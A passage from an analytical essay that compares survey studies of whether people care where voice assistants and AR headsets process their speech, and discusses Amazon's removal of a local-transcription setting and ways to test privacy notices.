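Bozkir and Kasneci don't report a manipulation check, a question testing whether participants noticed and understood what was different about their version. Their quality filters removed people who gave inconsistent ages, for example, but someone could pass every filter without remembering where the speech was processed. Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues took more care over wording in an earlier study, *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025). They first ran separate surveys with 93 people to confirm that readers found the helpful scenarios more beneficial than the unhelpful ones.

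People in the newer experiment may not have taken in where speech was processed. The statements on facilitating conditions include having the resources and knowledge to use the glasses. Running your own server takes a suitable computer and some skill, yet people who read about one averaged 3.63 on these statements, the same as the other two groups. They also gave the highest average rating for ease of use. Perhaps they judged only the glasses, since the statements mention nothing else, but few of them seem to have considered the work of installing software.

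Even a well-explained option can confuse people. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support. Participants considered several privacy controls and, after each one, had to pick its definition from a list. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks, but the remaining participants still had difficulty understanding how "local-only processing" worked. Being able to delete what they had disclosed made a bigger positive difference to them. Many also doubted that the controls would work as promised. People are unlikely to have understood phrases such as "the application cloud of the speech interaction service provider" any better.

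Another problem is that the generative-AI version of the description named ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude as examples, which many participants would have known as services that run in a company's data centre. A third of the people who saw those names then read that the processing happened inside the glasses. They could have imagined a similar model small enough to run there, but they could equally have disbelieved the description and assumed that the speech would go to OpenAI.

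Inattention and disbelief would both shrink the measured effect. Suppose only half of the participants took in the location and it had no influence on the rest. A true difference of 0.24 among those who took it in would then appear as 0.12 overall, and the interval for that half would run from about −0.05 to 0.53. The upper end is nearly as large as the effect of the reality-blocking feature. Half is only an illustrative figure, and without the missing check the real share is unknown. The experiment is good evidence that a brief mention of location does little to reassure people, but much weaker evidence that people who understand the difference don't care about it.

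### Did the statements cover what location changes?

Suppose a participant did take in the sentence and believed it. There were still good reasons to give much the same ratings.

The sentence about where processing happened applied only to speech. All participants had also read that the glasses could record where they looked and "your overall circumstances", and that apps could be installed. The mixed-reality version added that the glasses could record the wearer's surroundings. Participants rated statements about the whole system, so a careful reader might welcome local speech processing and still worry a great deal about everything else the glasses recorded.

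The security and privacy statements also poorly captured the main advantage of keeping speech away from the provider. Two of the three are about unauthorised people, but a provider that trains its models on recordings, or has contractors review them under its own terms, is not an unauthorised party. Some participants may have counted this as misuse, which the third statement covers, but averaging that statement with the other two would dilute any effect.

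It isn't obvious that the cloud should score worst on unauthorised access, since home servers can be exposed and headsets can be borrowed. A participant who considered burglars, flatmates and hackers could reasonably trust a large company's security team more than their own precautions. The three locations differ greatly in who routinely receives the speech, but the questionnaire barely covers this.

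The trust statements have a similar limitation, since they mention the system's security and the user's anonymity but not the company behind it. Katins and colleagues named these three statements "Trust" only after finding that people answered them alike and noticing that all three were positively worded. The wording may be part of the reason people answered them alike. In the tourist-guide test, answers to the trust statements didn't differ significantly between the two versions, although answers to the security and privacy statements did. With only about 50 people per version, that test could have missed a modest difference. Bozkir and Kasneci used the three parts of the questionnaire separately, which Katins and colleagues stop short of recommending.

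Finally, participants took no privacy risk, because they only imagined owning a headset and never spoke to one. Someone about to ask a real assistant about their test results has a reason to wonder who will hear the question, and may think more about where it is processed than someone completing an 11-minute survey for €2.75.

### Why might people really not mind?

Bozkir and Kasneci had expected the cloud to make people less willing to use the technology. They offer several explanations for why it didn't.

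One possible explanation is that services such as ChatGPT and Gemini have made it normal to send requests to a company's computers. This fits the sample, in which 854 of the 1,036 people were current users of generative AI. It would explain why the cloud didn't put people off, but not why trust was so low. People who use a cloud service every day evidently think it is worth using, but they don't necessarily believe it is private.

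Another explanation is that people worry more about other humans seeing their data than about which computer handles it. This comes from the earlier study by Bozkir and colleagues, in which 1,015 people in the United States and Germany considered an assistant app that could infer traits such as stress or a heart condition from their eye movements. Participants were generally less comfortable when friends, work contacts, the app company's employees or the public could access the data than when it stayed on the device. Comfort differed significantly between the device and the app's cloud for only one of the 11 traits, sexual preference.

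That study described the device condition even less explicitly than the newer study did. The question didn't mention sharing, and the researchers assumed participants would conclude that none took place. So the small gap between device and cloud may partly reflect people who didn't realise they were rating processing on the device.

The contrast between the cloud and the company's employees is more revealing, because storing recordings in a provider's cloud can give its employees access to them. Thousands of Amazon employees could open Alexa recordings because the recordings were in Amazon's cloud. If people accept "the cloud" but dislike staff having access, they may not realize that the first can involve the second. Bozkir and Kasneci's cloud sentence mentioned no staff, reviewers or contractors. The wording "on the provider's servers, where some of its employees can listen" might have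 produced a quite different result, and it would have been more accurate for many assistants.

The third explanation is *digital resignation*, in which people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Draper adds that feeling powerless can discourage individual or collective action on privacy.

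Resignation would explain both parts of the result. Resigned people report a lot of concern because they want privacy. But they also expect the company to get the data somehow, so an assurance that speech stays on the headset changes very little. This is consistent with the doubts Kwesi and colleagues recorded about whether privacy controls work.

The survey didn't measure resignation, so the evidence for it in this sample is indirect. Bozkir and Kasneci suggest it as a possibility for future research. In the earlier study, Bozkir and colleagues used resignation to explain why Americans were less concerned than Germans. Resignation can explain both low concern in one country and high concern in another, so it needs a more direct test. By Draper and Turow's definition, resigned people still want control, which seems to fit the worried Germans better than the relaxed Americans.

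This experiment can't distinguish confused participants, who don't know that the cloud gives more people access to their speech, from resigned ones, who know this but expect the headset to leak as well. Asking participants where their speech had gone and what they thought would happen to it there would separate the two groups. The difference matters to a company whose product really is private, because a clearer explanation might persuade confused customers, while resigned ones would probably want proof. Bozkir and Kasneci recommend clear and concise descriptions for everyday users and acknowledge that their findings need support from interviews or other qualitative research.

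They also point out that their participants were unusually familiar with AI, that most had no headset, and that some of those who read about simple voice commands may have assumed a generative AI was involved anyway. They argue that people form their real preferences through continuous use, so researchers would need to follow the same users over time. A wearer who discovers after a month that the provider has stored a private conversation may feel more strongly about where speech is processed than someone who has only read a sentence about it.

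## Why do other studies find that people care where data goes?

In a survey of 412 people in China, *Privacy across the boundary* found that participants thought a home assistant's data was at more risk once it left the home over the internet. The increase was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and it almost disappeared when the question mentioned the assistant's provider instead of the internet. This result is therefore closer than it seems to that of the headset experiment, in which the place of processing made no significant difference to people's concern.

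### What the participants in China rated

The researchers began with six focus groups, in which 21 young owners of home assistants discussed what made an assistant seem risky. They most often mentioned how far the data travels (14 times), followed by how sensitive it is (13) and who receives it (12). The main survey then tested distance and recipients across many kinds of data.

The study interprets its results using *privacy boundary theory*, which the communication scholar Sandra Petronio developed to explain how people decide what to tell each other. According to the theory, people regard private information as something they own, and they draw a boundary around those who may know it. Anyone they tell becomes a co-owner. The owners then need rules about how much to pass on, who else may know and who gets to decide. If you tell a friend about a medical test and the friend tells your boss,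 the friend has broken those rules, and you will probably be more guarded next time. For voice assistants, the theory predicts that worry jumps when data crosses a boundary, rather than growing steadily with distance.

Each participant considered 35 to 40 combinations of a task and a type of data, such as the payment details needed for shopping by voice. For each combination, they gave eight risk ratings, from 1 (least risky) to 7 (most risky), and also rated how aware they were of the data collection and how important it was. Each person therefore gave 350 to 400 answers, with five 90-second breaks. Forty of the participants also gave interviews.

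The table gives the average ratings. The last column multiplies each difference by 4/6 to convert it from a seven-point scale, which has six steps, to a five-point scale like the headset experiment's, which has four. The conversion is rough because the two questionnaires measured slightly different things.

| Where the data goes | Average risk (1 to 7) | Difference from device | Difference on a five-point scale |
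|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the device | 4.59 | – | – |
| Travels within the home | 4.55 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Travels over the internet | 4.89 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Shared within the provider's company | 4.66 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Shared with other companies | 4.85 | +0.26 | +0.17 |

The internet scored significantly higher than the home, and other companies scored significantly higher than the provider. The researchers call the increase "non-linear" and take it as evidence of boundaries around the home and the provider. The averages fit this, but device, home and internet have no natural spacing, so nobody can say what a linear increase across them would look like.

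Participants also disagreed more than the averages suggest. Kendall's *W* measures how similarly people rank a set of options, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For the device, home and internet, it was 0.16 over the whole survey, so many people evidently did not rate the internet riskiest. However, the paper gives values between 0.73 and 0.81 within each of five task categories, which would mean that almost everyone did. These figures are hard to reconcile, because people who rated the internet riskiest in every category should also have done so overall, and the lower figure is safer to rely on.

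The type of data mattered more than its destination. Data about communication averaged 4.89 and data about daily tasks 4.30, a gap almost twice as large as the one between the device and the internet. The destination mattered more for some tasks than for others. Sending data outside the home added 0.47 points when an assistant used a person's history to answer questions, which is close to what an LLM assistant does, but only 0.28 when it used their location to call a taxi. One interviewee called the taxi case an "agreed-upon exchange for that specific service".

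In both the Chinese survey and the headset experiment, people had some concern even about data that stayed on the device, rating it above the midpoint of 4. The Chinese questionnaire listed harms such as illegal trading, data breaches and surveillance before the ratings, which may have increased concern. People in both studies also gave similar ratings to data that stayed on one device and data that went to another computer they owned.

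### "Over the internet" and "to the provider"

An Echo speaker sends requests over the internet to Amazon, its provider. *Privacy across the boundary* includes this transmission to the provider's cloud in its internet category. Yet the internet scored 4.89 and the provider 4.66.

The wording probably explains much of this gap. In the English translation of the questionnaire, the internet item describes data "transmitted to the entire broad network", which could sound as if anybody online might see it. The provider item describes sharing within the company that runs the assistant and gives Amazon and Alexa as an example, so readers may imagine a familiar business.

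The headset experiment described processing in the cloud of the company providing the speech service, but did not mention sending data over a network. Its closest match in the Chinese survey is therefore the provider item, which scored only 0.07 points above the device. The two studies thus found nearly the same result on this similar question.

The results on encryption support the same conclusion. When the item added that the data was encrypted in transit, the internet's rating fell and was no longer statistically distinguishable from the home's in any of the five categories. Commercial assistants normally encrypt speech in transit, so the encrypted version describes ordinary use more accurately, and in that version the effect of data leaving the home largely disappears.

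Here, people's sense of privacy changed although their data was just as exposed, since the provider still decrypts the speech. One interviewee said that encryption deals with how data is transported, not who can access it. A company could thus make its customers feel safer by mentioning a protection it has used for years.

Promises of anonymity worked less well. They lowered the risk rating for the provider to about that of the device, but the rating for other companies stayed significantly above the device's in four of the five categories. The reduction also depended on the type of data. For sharing with other companies, it was 0.22 points for email history and 0.01 for preferences from a voice game. One interviewee worried that data "anonymous today might not be anonymous tomorrow". That worry is sensible for speech, because voices are recognisable and software misses many of the names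 in a transcript.

The questionnaire's example of sharing with another company is Google Assistant passing data to OpenAI. Many headset apps rely on an outside LLM supplier in this way, which is the kind of sharing that worried people more. The paper suggests that an assistant should announce aloud when it is about to send a request to another company. This seems more useful than a general notice that data may go to "the cloud", because users learn who will receive their data while they can still object.

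### Computers and people as recipients

In the eye-tracking survey by Bozkir and colleagues, people minded human recipients more than computers. Linda Lee and colleagues had earlier found something similar in *Information disclosure concerns in the age of wearable computing* (2016), when they asked people about an imaginary head-worn device. People were significantly more upset at the thought of friends, work contacts or the public getting their data than an app's server getting it.

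The eye-tracking survey also shows how much each recipient of the data affected people's comfort. The table compares each recipient with the version in which the data stayed on the device, across the 11 traits that the imagined assistant app could infer. The percentages are changes in the odds of giving a more comfortable answer, calculated here from the study's regression coefficients. Each range runs from the least affected trait to the most affected.

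| Recipient | Odds of a more comfortable answer | Traits with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| The app's cloud | From 41% higher to 23% lower | 1 of 11 |
| The app company's employees | 21% to 51% lower | 10 of 11 |
| The public | 33% to 68% lower | 11 of 11 |
| Friends | 39% to 74% lower | 11 of 11 |
| Work contacts | 52% to 76% lower | 11 of 11 |

People's comfort differed between the cloud and the device only for sexual preference, where they were *more* comfortable with the cloud. This difference may well be a false positive, because 11 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 43% chance of producing at least one.

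How the data would be used also affected comfort, and the details again suggest that participants worried mainly about people receiving their data. Some participants read about a helpful use of each trait, and others read about an unwelcome one. For AR glasses, average comfort on the five-point scale was less than a point lower in the unwelcome version for nine of the traits, but 1.44 points lower for work activity and 1.34 points lower for a heart condition. In the unwelcome versions for those two traits, the app reported to the participant's employer. The versions also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

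The interviews in China fit this explanation. One participant said the internet seemed riskier because more individuals could get hold of the data. Others compared sharing with outside companies to gossip, or to a bodyguard who lets strangers into the house. People may rate a network as risky because they imagine somebody at the other end.

If people worry mainly about other people receiving their data, the home server's reassuring scores are open to doubt. Friends and work contacts bothered people more than a company's employees did, and the administrator of a home server is often a partner or flatmate. Neither survey asked about this kind of administrator. Respondents might rate a home server worse than any cloud described to them if they were told that a flatmate could open the recordings.

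### Rating one option or comparing several

Participants in China rated every destination, while those in the headset experiment saw only one. This could produce different results in two ways.

One is statistical. Some people give high risk ratings to everything and others give low ones. When separate groups rate different options, this variation makes the difference between the groups less certain. When the same people rate both options, much of it cancels out. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings, *n* is the number of people rating each option, and *r* is the correlation between one person's two ratings, then:

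standard error with separate groups = *σ* √(2 / *n*)

standard error with the same people = *σ* √(2(1 − *r*) / *n*)

For example, if *r* is 0.8, the second error is less than half the first, and an experiment with separate groups would need five times as many people in each group to be equally precise. The Chinese survey could therefore detect a small difference that the headset experiment would probably miss. In this case, the difference is real, but the two studies had different chances of finding it.

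The other way is psychological, because people can infer from a list of destinations that destination is supposed to matter. Someone who had never wondered where an assistant sends their shopping list may start to care when they see "local devices" a few lines above "the entire broad network". They may also guess what the researchers expect. The comparison would then create part of the difference it measures. However, participants weren't just raising their ratings a little for each step outward, or they would have rated the home above the device.

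Comparing separate groups can reveal differences that people feel strongly about. Bozkir and colleagues did this with only about 170 people for each recipient and still found that employees' access made people less comfortable. The headset experiment had about twice as many people for each location, so its use of separate groups can't be the whole reason why location made so little difference.

Comparing several options doesn't guarantee an effect either. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, in *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, showed each of 157 Americans 12 descriptions of research projects in which they would talk to a language model. The descriptions differed in seven details, including how long the researchers would keep the data and whether they would use it to train the model. In each description, the model was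 either ChatGPT, developed by OpenAI, or "ScienGPT", developed by the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. The developer had no significant overall effect on willingness to take part, comfort, trust or any other rating.

The descriptions named the model's developer but not where the model ran, so the study didn't test location. A university can run a company's model on its own computers, and a public agency can rent a company's cloud. The study is still useful here because people saw both developers and mostly rated them alike. Seven details changed from one description to the next, so the developer stood out less than the destinations did in the Chinese questionnaire. Also, 84% of participants said they didn't know about the distinction between corporate and independent models. The developer did matter in a few combinations. For example, people were less willing to take part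 with OpenAI's model when the topic was medical advice and the data would not train the model. But Alzughbi and colleagues tested many combinations, and some would look significant by chance.

Anonymity had by far the strongest effect in their study, unlike in the Chinese one. The promise was firmer, since participants in the fully anonymous version were told that nobody could trace the conversation back to them, whereas the Chinese questionnaire mentioned only "appropriate anonymization". The recipients were also mainly researchers, whom people may trust more than unnamed companies. The effect of a privacy assurance seems to depend heavily on how specific it is and who gives it.

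Both ways of asking match real situations. A shopper choosing between two headsets can compare a local assistant with a cloud one, as the participants in China did. Someone who already owns a headset normally has one assistant and nothing to compare it with. A label about on-device processing might therefore help sell a headset but do little to change how its owner feels about it a month later.

### Could both results be right?

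The figures from Bozkir and Kasneci are compatible with a true difference of −0.03 to 0.27 points between the headset and the cloud. The effect of the internet in China, about 0.20 on the same scale, is inside that range, so the two studies don't contradict each other even if we ignore the differences in wording.

A small sample is still a weak explanation on its own, because an experiment the size of the headset study would have found a significant result about three times in four if the true difference had been 0.20. But if the true difference was closer to 0.05, the converted gap between the device and the provider in China, the experiment had about a one in ten chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 6,000 people for each location.

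Most likely, people worry very slightly more about the provider's cloud than about their own device, and considerably more when the wording suggests strangers or staff. If so, a headset company that wants to reassure its customers should tell them who can listen, provided it can do so truthfully. "None of our employees can hear this" addresses a worry that appeared in both Germany and the United States, while "Processed on your device" leaves customers to work out whether the people they are worried about can listen.

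### Home and country

Two other differences between the studies may matter, though the evidence on them is thinner.

A smart speaker sits in a home, and the interviews in China suggest that people care whether data leaves that space. One participant said that sending data out was like letting something unknown into a private space. Another felt in control while the data stayed in the home and lost that feeling once it left. People may wear a headset outside the home, such as on a train, and the headset experiment used the phrase "your own server" without saying that the server was in the home. If people care about data leaving the home, they have less reason to react to a description of a headset.

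Bozkir and colleagues compared AR glasses with phones and found no difference in comfort for any of the 11 traits. This suggests that the kind of device matters little, but people take both devices with them when they leave home, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of the home.

The effect of country is even harder to judge. *Privacy across the boundary* suggests that strong family ties in China may make the home feel like one shared private space, and that a dislike of uncertainty may increase distrust of outside companies. It surveyed only people in China, so these explanations remain guesses. Most of its participants were also graduates.

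Germans were generally more concerned than Americans in the eye-tracking survey. But country differences would explain the conflicting results only if the gap in concern between device and cloud processing were larger in China than in Germany. People can be very worried about privacy and still show no gap, if they distrust the device as much as the cloud.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

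A single experiment could test most of these explanations by using both study designs with the same people. Each participant would first read and rate one randomly chosen description, as in the headset experiment. They would then say where the speech went and who could hear it, which would show whether they had understood the description. Finally, they would rate all the other descriptions side by side, as in the Chinese survey.

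The descriptions would share everything except these phrases:

| Description | What it would test |
|---|---|
| "The headset processes your speech" | The baseline |
| "A computer in your home processes your speech" | Whether people extend their trust in the device to the rest of the home |
| "A computer in your home processes your speech, and the person who runs it can listen" | Whether a known person worries people more than a company |
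| "The provider's cloud processes your speech" | The effect of location alone |
| "Your speech travels over the internet to the provider's cloud" | Whether mentioning the journey adds to the worry |
| "The provider's cloud processes your speech, and some employees can listen" | Whether human access adds to the worry |

If people rated the fourth and fifth descriptions differently, wording would explain part of the conflict, because both describe the same arrangement. If only the versions that mention a listener stood out in the ratings, people would be reacting to human access. If the gap between the headset and the cloud appeared only in the later ratings, the average gap in the first ratings would show why. If that gap was close to zero, the comparison had created the worry. If it was about as large as in the later ratings but too uncertain to be significant, the comparison had only made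 the worry easier to detect.

About 380 people per description, or 2,300 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 points in the first ratings. To test the effects of home and country, the researchers would repeat the experiment with a smart speaker in place of the headset, and in both China and Germany. This would cost much more, because detecting whether a gap is 0.20 points larger for one device than for the other takes four times as many people as detecting a gap of that size, or about 9,000. It would make sense to start with the wording, which is cheaper to test and can be changed without building anything new.

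## Do people know where their speech goes, and do they act on it?

In experiments on trust, researchers tell participants where a device processes their speech, but people who buy a smart speaker usually have to find this out themselves. Surveys since 2019 suggest that many owners haven't, and that few use the privacy settings. Owners who don't use the settings may still care about privacy, since many don't know the settings exist.

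### What owners know about their recordings

*Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers. At the time, both companies kept recordings indefinitely by default. Only 48% of the owners knew this. Another 41% thought the company kept their audio for a limited time, 4% thought it kept nothing, and 6% were unsure.

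Fewer people knew they could review or delete their recordings. Over half (56%) had never heard of the web page where they could play back their requests, and nearly half of those who had heard of it didn't know they could delete recordings there. Only nine of the 116 had ever deleted one.

The researchers then used a browser extension to fetch each person's history from Amazon or Google and play them five recordings picked at random. More than a tenth of the recordings were accidental. One parent wrote, "I was kind of shocked to hear my son's voice in the recording." After listening, 45% of the owners said they would delete at least one recording if they had the option. Fewer would probably do it at home, since saying so in a survey takes no effort. But only 8% had ever deleted anything, and the size of the gap suggests that many owners had left their recordings alone because they had never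 come across them.

The other 55% wanted to keep every recording they heard, often because the requests were dull. The sample may also have left out the most worried owners, who would be unlikely to install a stranger's software that reads their Alexa history.

Owners accepted a week's storage for 91% of the recordings and a year's for 58%, but objected to indefinite storage for 47%. They rated uses of the transcript almost the same as uses of the recording. If that is typical, people may see a company that transcribes speech locally and uploads only the text as little better than one that uploads the recording.

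For *Alexa, How Do You Protect My Privacy?*, Hernández Acosta and Reinhardt surveyed 1,103 smart-speaker owners in Germany in August 2022, with quotas for age, gender and education. They asked where the owners' brand of speaker processed their data. Only 29% answered correctly, and 24% said they didn't know. Of those who gave an answer, 38% were right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing between "on the device", "online" and "partly both".

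Owners of Apple's HomePod, which processes some commands on the device, did no better overall. Only 14% of all participants knew how long the company kept their data. The researchers counted "indefinitely" as the right answer, so people who had set their speaker to delete recordings sooner may have been marked wrong for a correct answer.

For each privacy setting, most participants had never used it. The most common reason was not knowing that the settings existed (32%), ahead of not caring about them (20%).

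People can also be too pessimistic. Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*, cite a laboratory study in which 58% of users thought their smart device stored their data forever, when it discarded the data after a time.

### Young users

Even people who grew up with voice assistants seem unsure what happens to their recordings and how to control it. Campbell, De Clark and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 26 Canadians aged 16 to 24 for *Convenience vs. Control*. Participants didn't know whether anyone saved their recordings, and several couldn't find the privacy controls. One rated their confidence in managing the settings at "0%". Another wasn't sure that the mute button on their Alexa speaker worked.

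A related survey of 469 Canadians of the same ages looked at who takes precautions, such as deleting their history or disabling a microphone. In *Negotiating Privacy with Smart Voice Assistants* (2026), Campbell, Sheikho Al Jasem and Shrestha combined the answers into two scores. They first converted each scale to standard units, written *z*, in which 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it:

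risk score = *z*(perceived risk) − *z*(perceived benefit)

control score = [*z*(confidence with settings) + *z*(trust in data practices)] / 2 − *z*(perceived benefit)

People with higher control or risk scores took more precautions. When the published coefficients were converted to a common scale, a one-standard-deviation rise in the control score went with 0.21 points more protective behaviour on a five-point scale, compared with 0.12 for the risk score. People therefore seem more likely to act on their worry when they think they can do something about it.

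Together, the two scores, age and frequency of use explained only 13% of the variation in behaviour. The researchers surveyed people only once, so some may have become confident by changing their settings rather than the other way round. Daily users had low control scores, which the researchers interpret as a weaker sense of control. But the formula subtracts perceived benefit, so someone who finds the assistant very useful also gets a low score.

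### What happens when owners find out

If ignorance were the main obstacle, showing people what their devices do should change their attitudes. Khatun and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In the first study, 35 people installed IoT Inspector, a program that lists the internet addresses each smart device in a home contacts. After browsing the results for at least five minutes, 28 of them agreed at least somewhat that most of their expectations had proved right. Only 11 had agreed beforehand that their devices kept their best interests in mind. At least 17 of the 28 had therefore not agreed, and some of them had presumably expected bad results. The participants were unusual, since all of them had joined a waiting list for a monitoring tool, and another 117 people answered the first questionnaire but not the second.

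The second study was an online experiment with 132 American owners of smart speakers, televisions or cameras. Each saw an invented report presented as an analysis of their own device. Both versions of the report showed the same amount of traffic to the manufacturer, but one showed 90 kilobytes uploaded to advertising companies and the other 1.2 megabytes, about 13 times as much.

Around 59% of participants said the report matched their expectations, whichever version they saw, but their reasons differed. Some already knew about this kind of collection, others were relieved that there wasn't more of it, and 15 saw it as normal or unavoidable, which is consistent with digital resignation. The version made no significant difference to average concern about data collection, satisfaction or intention to keep using the device. A separate group of 30 people who saw both reports clearly noticed the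 difference between them, so the result wasn't due to the difference being hard to see. But with only about 66 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest change.

The invented reports concerned advertising, so they don't show how people would react to learning where a device processes their speech. IoT Inspector couldn't show that either. It can detect that an Echo contacted Amazon, but not whether the Echo sent a recording, a transcript or a check for updates, because it doesn't read the contents of the traffic.

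### How Amazon withdrew local transcription

Until March 28, 2025, some Echo owners could turn on a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". Consumer Action Taskforce's *Amazon Echo changes terms of voice usage* uses archived copies of Amazon's help pages to date the setting to 2022 or earlier. With it on, the speaker turned a request into text and sent that to Amazon's cloud to be interpreted, as the journalist Jennifer Tuohy explained in NPR's *Amazon smart speakers disable a privacy setting that allowed local storage of voice recordings* (2025). Amazon would have received the full text of the clinic reminder without the voice recording.

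According to Newsday, only the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15 could do the transcription themselves, and only for American customers with devices set to English. An Amazon help page, quoted in the blog post *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, lists the fourth-generation Echo instead of the Dot. The help page is probably right, because it lists the Dot separately, among six models that could use the setting only by sending their audio to one of the three main models on the same home network. In a household with a Dot and an Echo Show 10 or 15, the Show was in effect a small home server, though Amazon controlled the software.

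Alexa still sent some audio out of the house for calls, messages and announcements, for teaching the assistant to recognise someone's voice, and for Alexa Guard, which listens for sounds such as alarms. Owners who used the setting also lost several functions, including live translation.

On March 14, Amazon emailed the people using the setting to say it would end in two weeks. The company was adding generative AI to Alexa and said the new features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". This explains why the language model has to run in a data centre, but not why the recording has to go there. Amazon's cloud was already interpreting these owners' requests from transcripts, and an LLM can do the same. The blog post mentions another possible reason, more powerful voice recognition that can't run on the speaker. Tuohy said Amazon's main reason was that so few people used the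 setting.

The change also applied to owners who didn't want the new assistant. KIRO 7's *Amazon drops ‘Do Not Send Voice Recordings’ setting with AI upgrade* quotes one who had "zero interest in the enhanced Alexa". TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests* responded to the alarm elsewhere by pointing out that most Echo owners lost nothing, because they had never had the option.

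Amazon switched users of the old setting to "Don't save recordings". According to Android Authority's *Your Amazon Echo is losing the ability to process Alexa commands on-device* (2025), Amazon also said it would delete any recordings it had saved.

| Alexa setting | Does Amazon receive the voice? | Does Amazon receive the words? |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes, and keeps the recording until the user deletes it | Yes |
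| "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" (until March 28, 2025) | No, apart from calls and the other exceptions | Yes |
| "Don't save recordings" | Yes, but deletes the recording after processing the request | Yes, and keeps the transcript for 30 days after the chat's last use |

The difference between the last two rows matters because under the old setting Amazon had no recording of an ordinary request that it could mishandle, while under the new one the owner relies on Amazon to delete each recording. The FTC's complaint described years of errors in Amazon's deletion systems.

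Some press coverage confused these arrangements. Android Authority described the old setting as on-device processing of commands, although the cloud still interpreted them. KIRO 7 described it as a way to stop Amazon saving recordings, which is what the other setting does. An owner who learned about the change from the news could easily have misunderstood what they had lost.

### How few people used it, and why

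Amazon put the share of people who used the setting at under 0.03%, according to news reports. KIRO 7 traces the figure to a company statement to the *New York Post* and calls it a share of Echo users, while Newsday calls it a share of customers. Neither says whether it includes people whose speakers didn't offer the setting.

The percentage could understate uptake among people who were able to turn the setting on. Suppose it covers all Alexa customers worldwide, and one in 20 of them had a suitable speaker, lived in the United States and used it in English. Uptake among those eligible customers would then be up to 0.6%. If only one in five of them had heard of the setting, up to 3% of the people with a real choice chose it. The one-in-20 and one-in-five shares are invented, but limited awareness is a realistic assumption. The blogger had an Echo Dot that supported the setting and hadn't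 known about it.

Even a well-informed owner had reasons to leave the setting off. It disabled some useful functions, and it withheld the voice recording but still sent the text of what was said, so it did very little for someone who worried mainly about what they said to Alexa. The low uptake is therefore weak evidence that people don't care where Alexa processes their speech. It isn't evidence of hidden demand either, since even 3% would be a small minority.

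When Hernández Acosta and Reinhardt asked German owners about four options for local storage and processing, the most popular was to process all recordings and transcripts locally. That is more complete protection than Amazon ever offered. But the question didn't include a price or any lost functions, so the answers don't show whether people would still choose this option if it had those drawbacks.

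### What people will pay or give up

Researchers try to measure that choice with conjoint studies. Participants repeatedly pick between imaginary products with different features and prices, and the researchers use these choices to estimate how much each feature is worth to participants.

In a 2020 conjoint study of digital assistants, people were willing to pay €21.39 a month for the version they liked best. The versions differed in how much they told users about their personal data, how they explained the assistant's decisions and how much the privacy controls resembled a game. Participants would pay about 24% more for game-like controls than for plain ones. Where speech was processed wasn't one of the features, so the study isn't evidence that anyone would pay for local processing.

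Zibuschka and colleagues included processing location in a 2016 study, together with control over access to data and notices about its use. Their participants would pay €19.97 a month for an assistant with intelligent access controls and notices. That price is for the whole package, so we can't tell how much of it was for location. Mihale-Wilson and colleagues (2017) put the figure at €25.85 for an assistant with full encryption and distributed storage that an outside auditor had certified, but those features concern where data is kept more than where speech is processed.

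All three amounts are probably more than people would really spend, because nobody had to pay. They are close to the $19.99 a month that Amazon announced for the new Alexa, which Prime members get free. In a 2019 conjoint study of online storage, Naous and Legner found that users wouldn't pay anything for extra security and privacy.

Some people do give up convenience to protect their privacy. About 8% of the owners in Malkin and colleagues' survey had turned off the microphone or unplugged the speaker for this reason. One of the young Canadians had disconnected their phone's internal microphone and made calls over Bluetooth instead. But another accepted every permission request from school apps because they needed the apps. These people were deciding whether a device could hear them at all, and none of them had the option of a slightly more expensive or slower assistant that kept their speech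 at home.

### Lights, switches and labels

An Echo shows a blue light while it streams a request to the cloud, and the owner can set it to play a tone as well. A red light comes on when the owner presses the button that turns the microphones off. These signals show when the speaker can capture or send speech, but not who receives it or how long they keep it.

Many people doubt the signals even when they are accurate. In *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026), Do, Wu and colleagues attribute this to controls that don't show users how they work. Anyone can see that tape over a camera blocks the view, but owners can't tell whether a muted speaker is still listening. Some people therefore unplug the speaker, even though they have to wait for it to restart.

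Do and colleagues recommend controls that people can check with their own senses, for example through an indicator linked to the sensor's power supply. They report that three prototypes, for a webcam, a microphone and a contactless tag, increased trust compared with existing devices. That trust seems justified for unwanted capture, which the designs are meant to prevent physically. But the researchers deliberately left out what happens to data after a sensor collects it. If the owner switches the microphone on and asks about a medical test, the provider receives as much as it would from an existing device.

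Labels and notices could cover that later stage. Researchers have designed labels for smart devices, modelled on food labels, that list the sensors, the purpose of collection and any sharing with other companies. Based on their focus groups, Campbell and colleagues recommend such labels, along with 30-second tutorials and receipts for deleted recordings. The focus groups are good evidence that young people struggle with today's settings, but the researchers didn't test whether the remedies work. The spoken notice suggested in *Privacy across the boundary* is also only a proposal. Apple's Google Cloud notice already does something similar on screen for a few features.

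### When is higher trust a good result?

Increased trust in a device is a poor measure of whether a privacy control works, though many tests use it, because a misleading notice can raise trust just as an honest one can. Trust is warranted when the system does what the user relies on it to do and the user has good reason to think so. The young Canadian who doubted the mute button was wrong to distrust it if the button cut the power as Amazon describes. Owners in 2019 who felt safe because they thought companies soon deleted their audio were also mistaken.

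A better test would use two systems, one that protects speech well and one that doesn't, and check whether a notice helps people tell them apart:

improvement = (trust in the good system − trust in the bad one, with the notice) − (the same difference without it)

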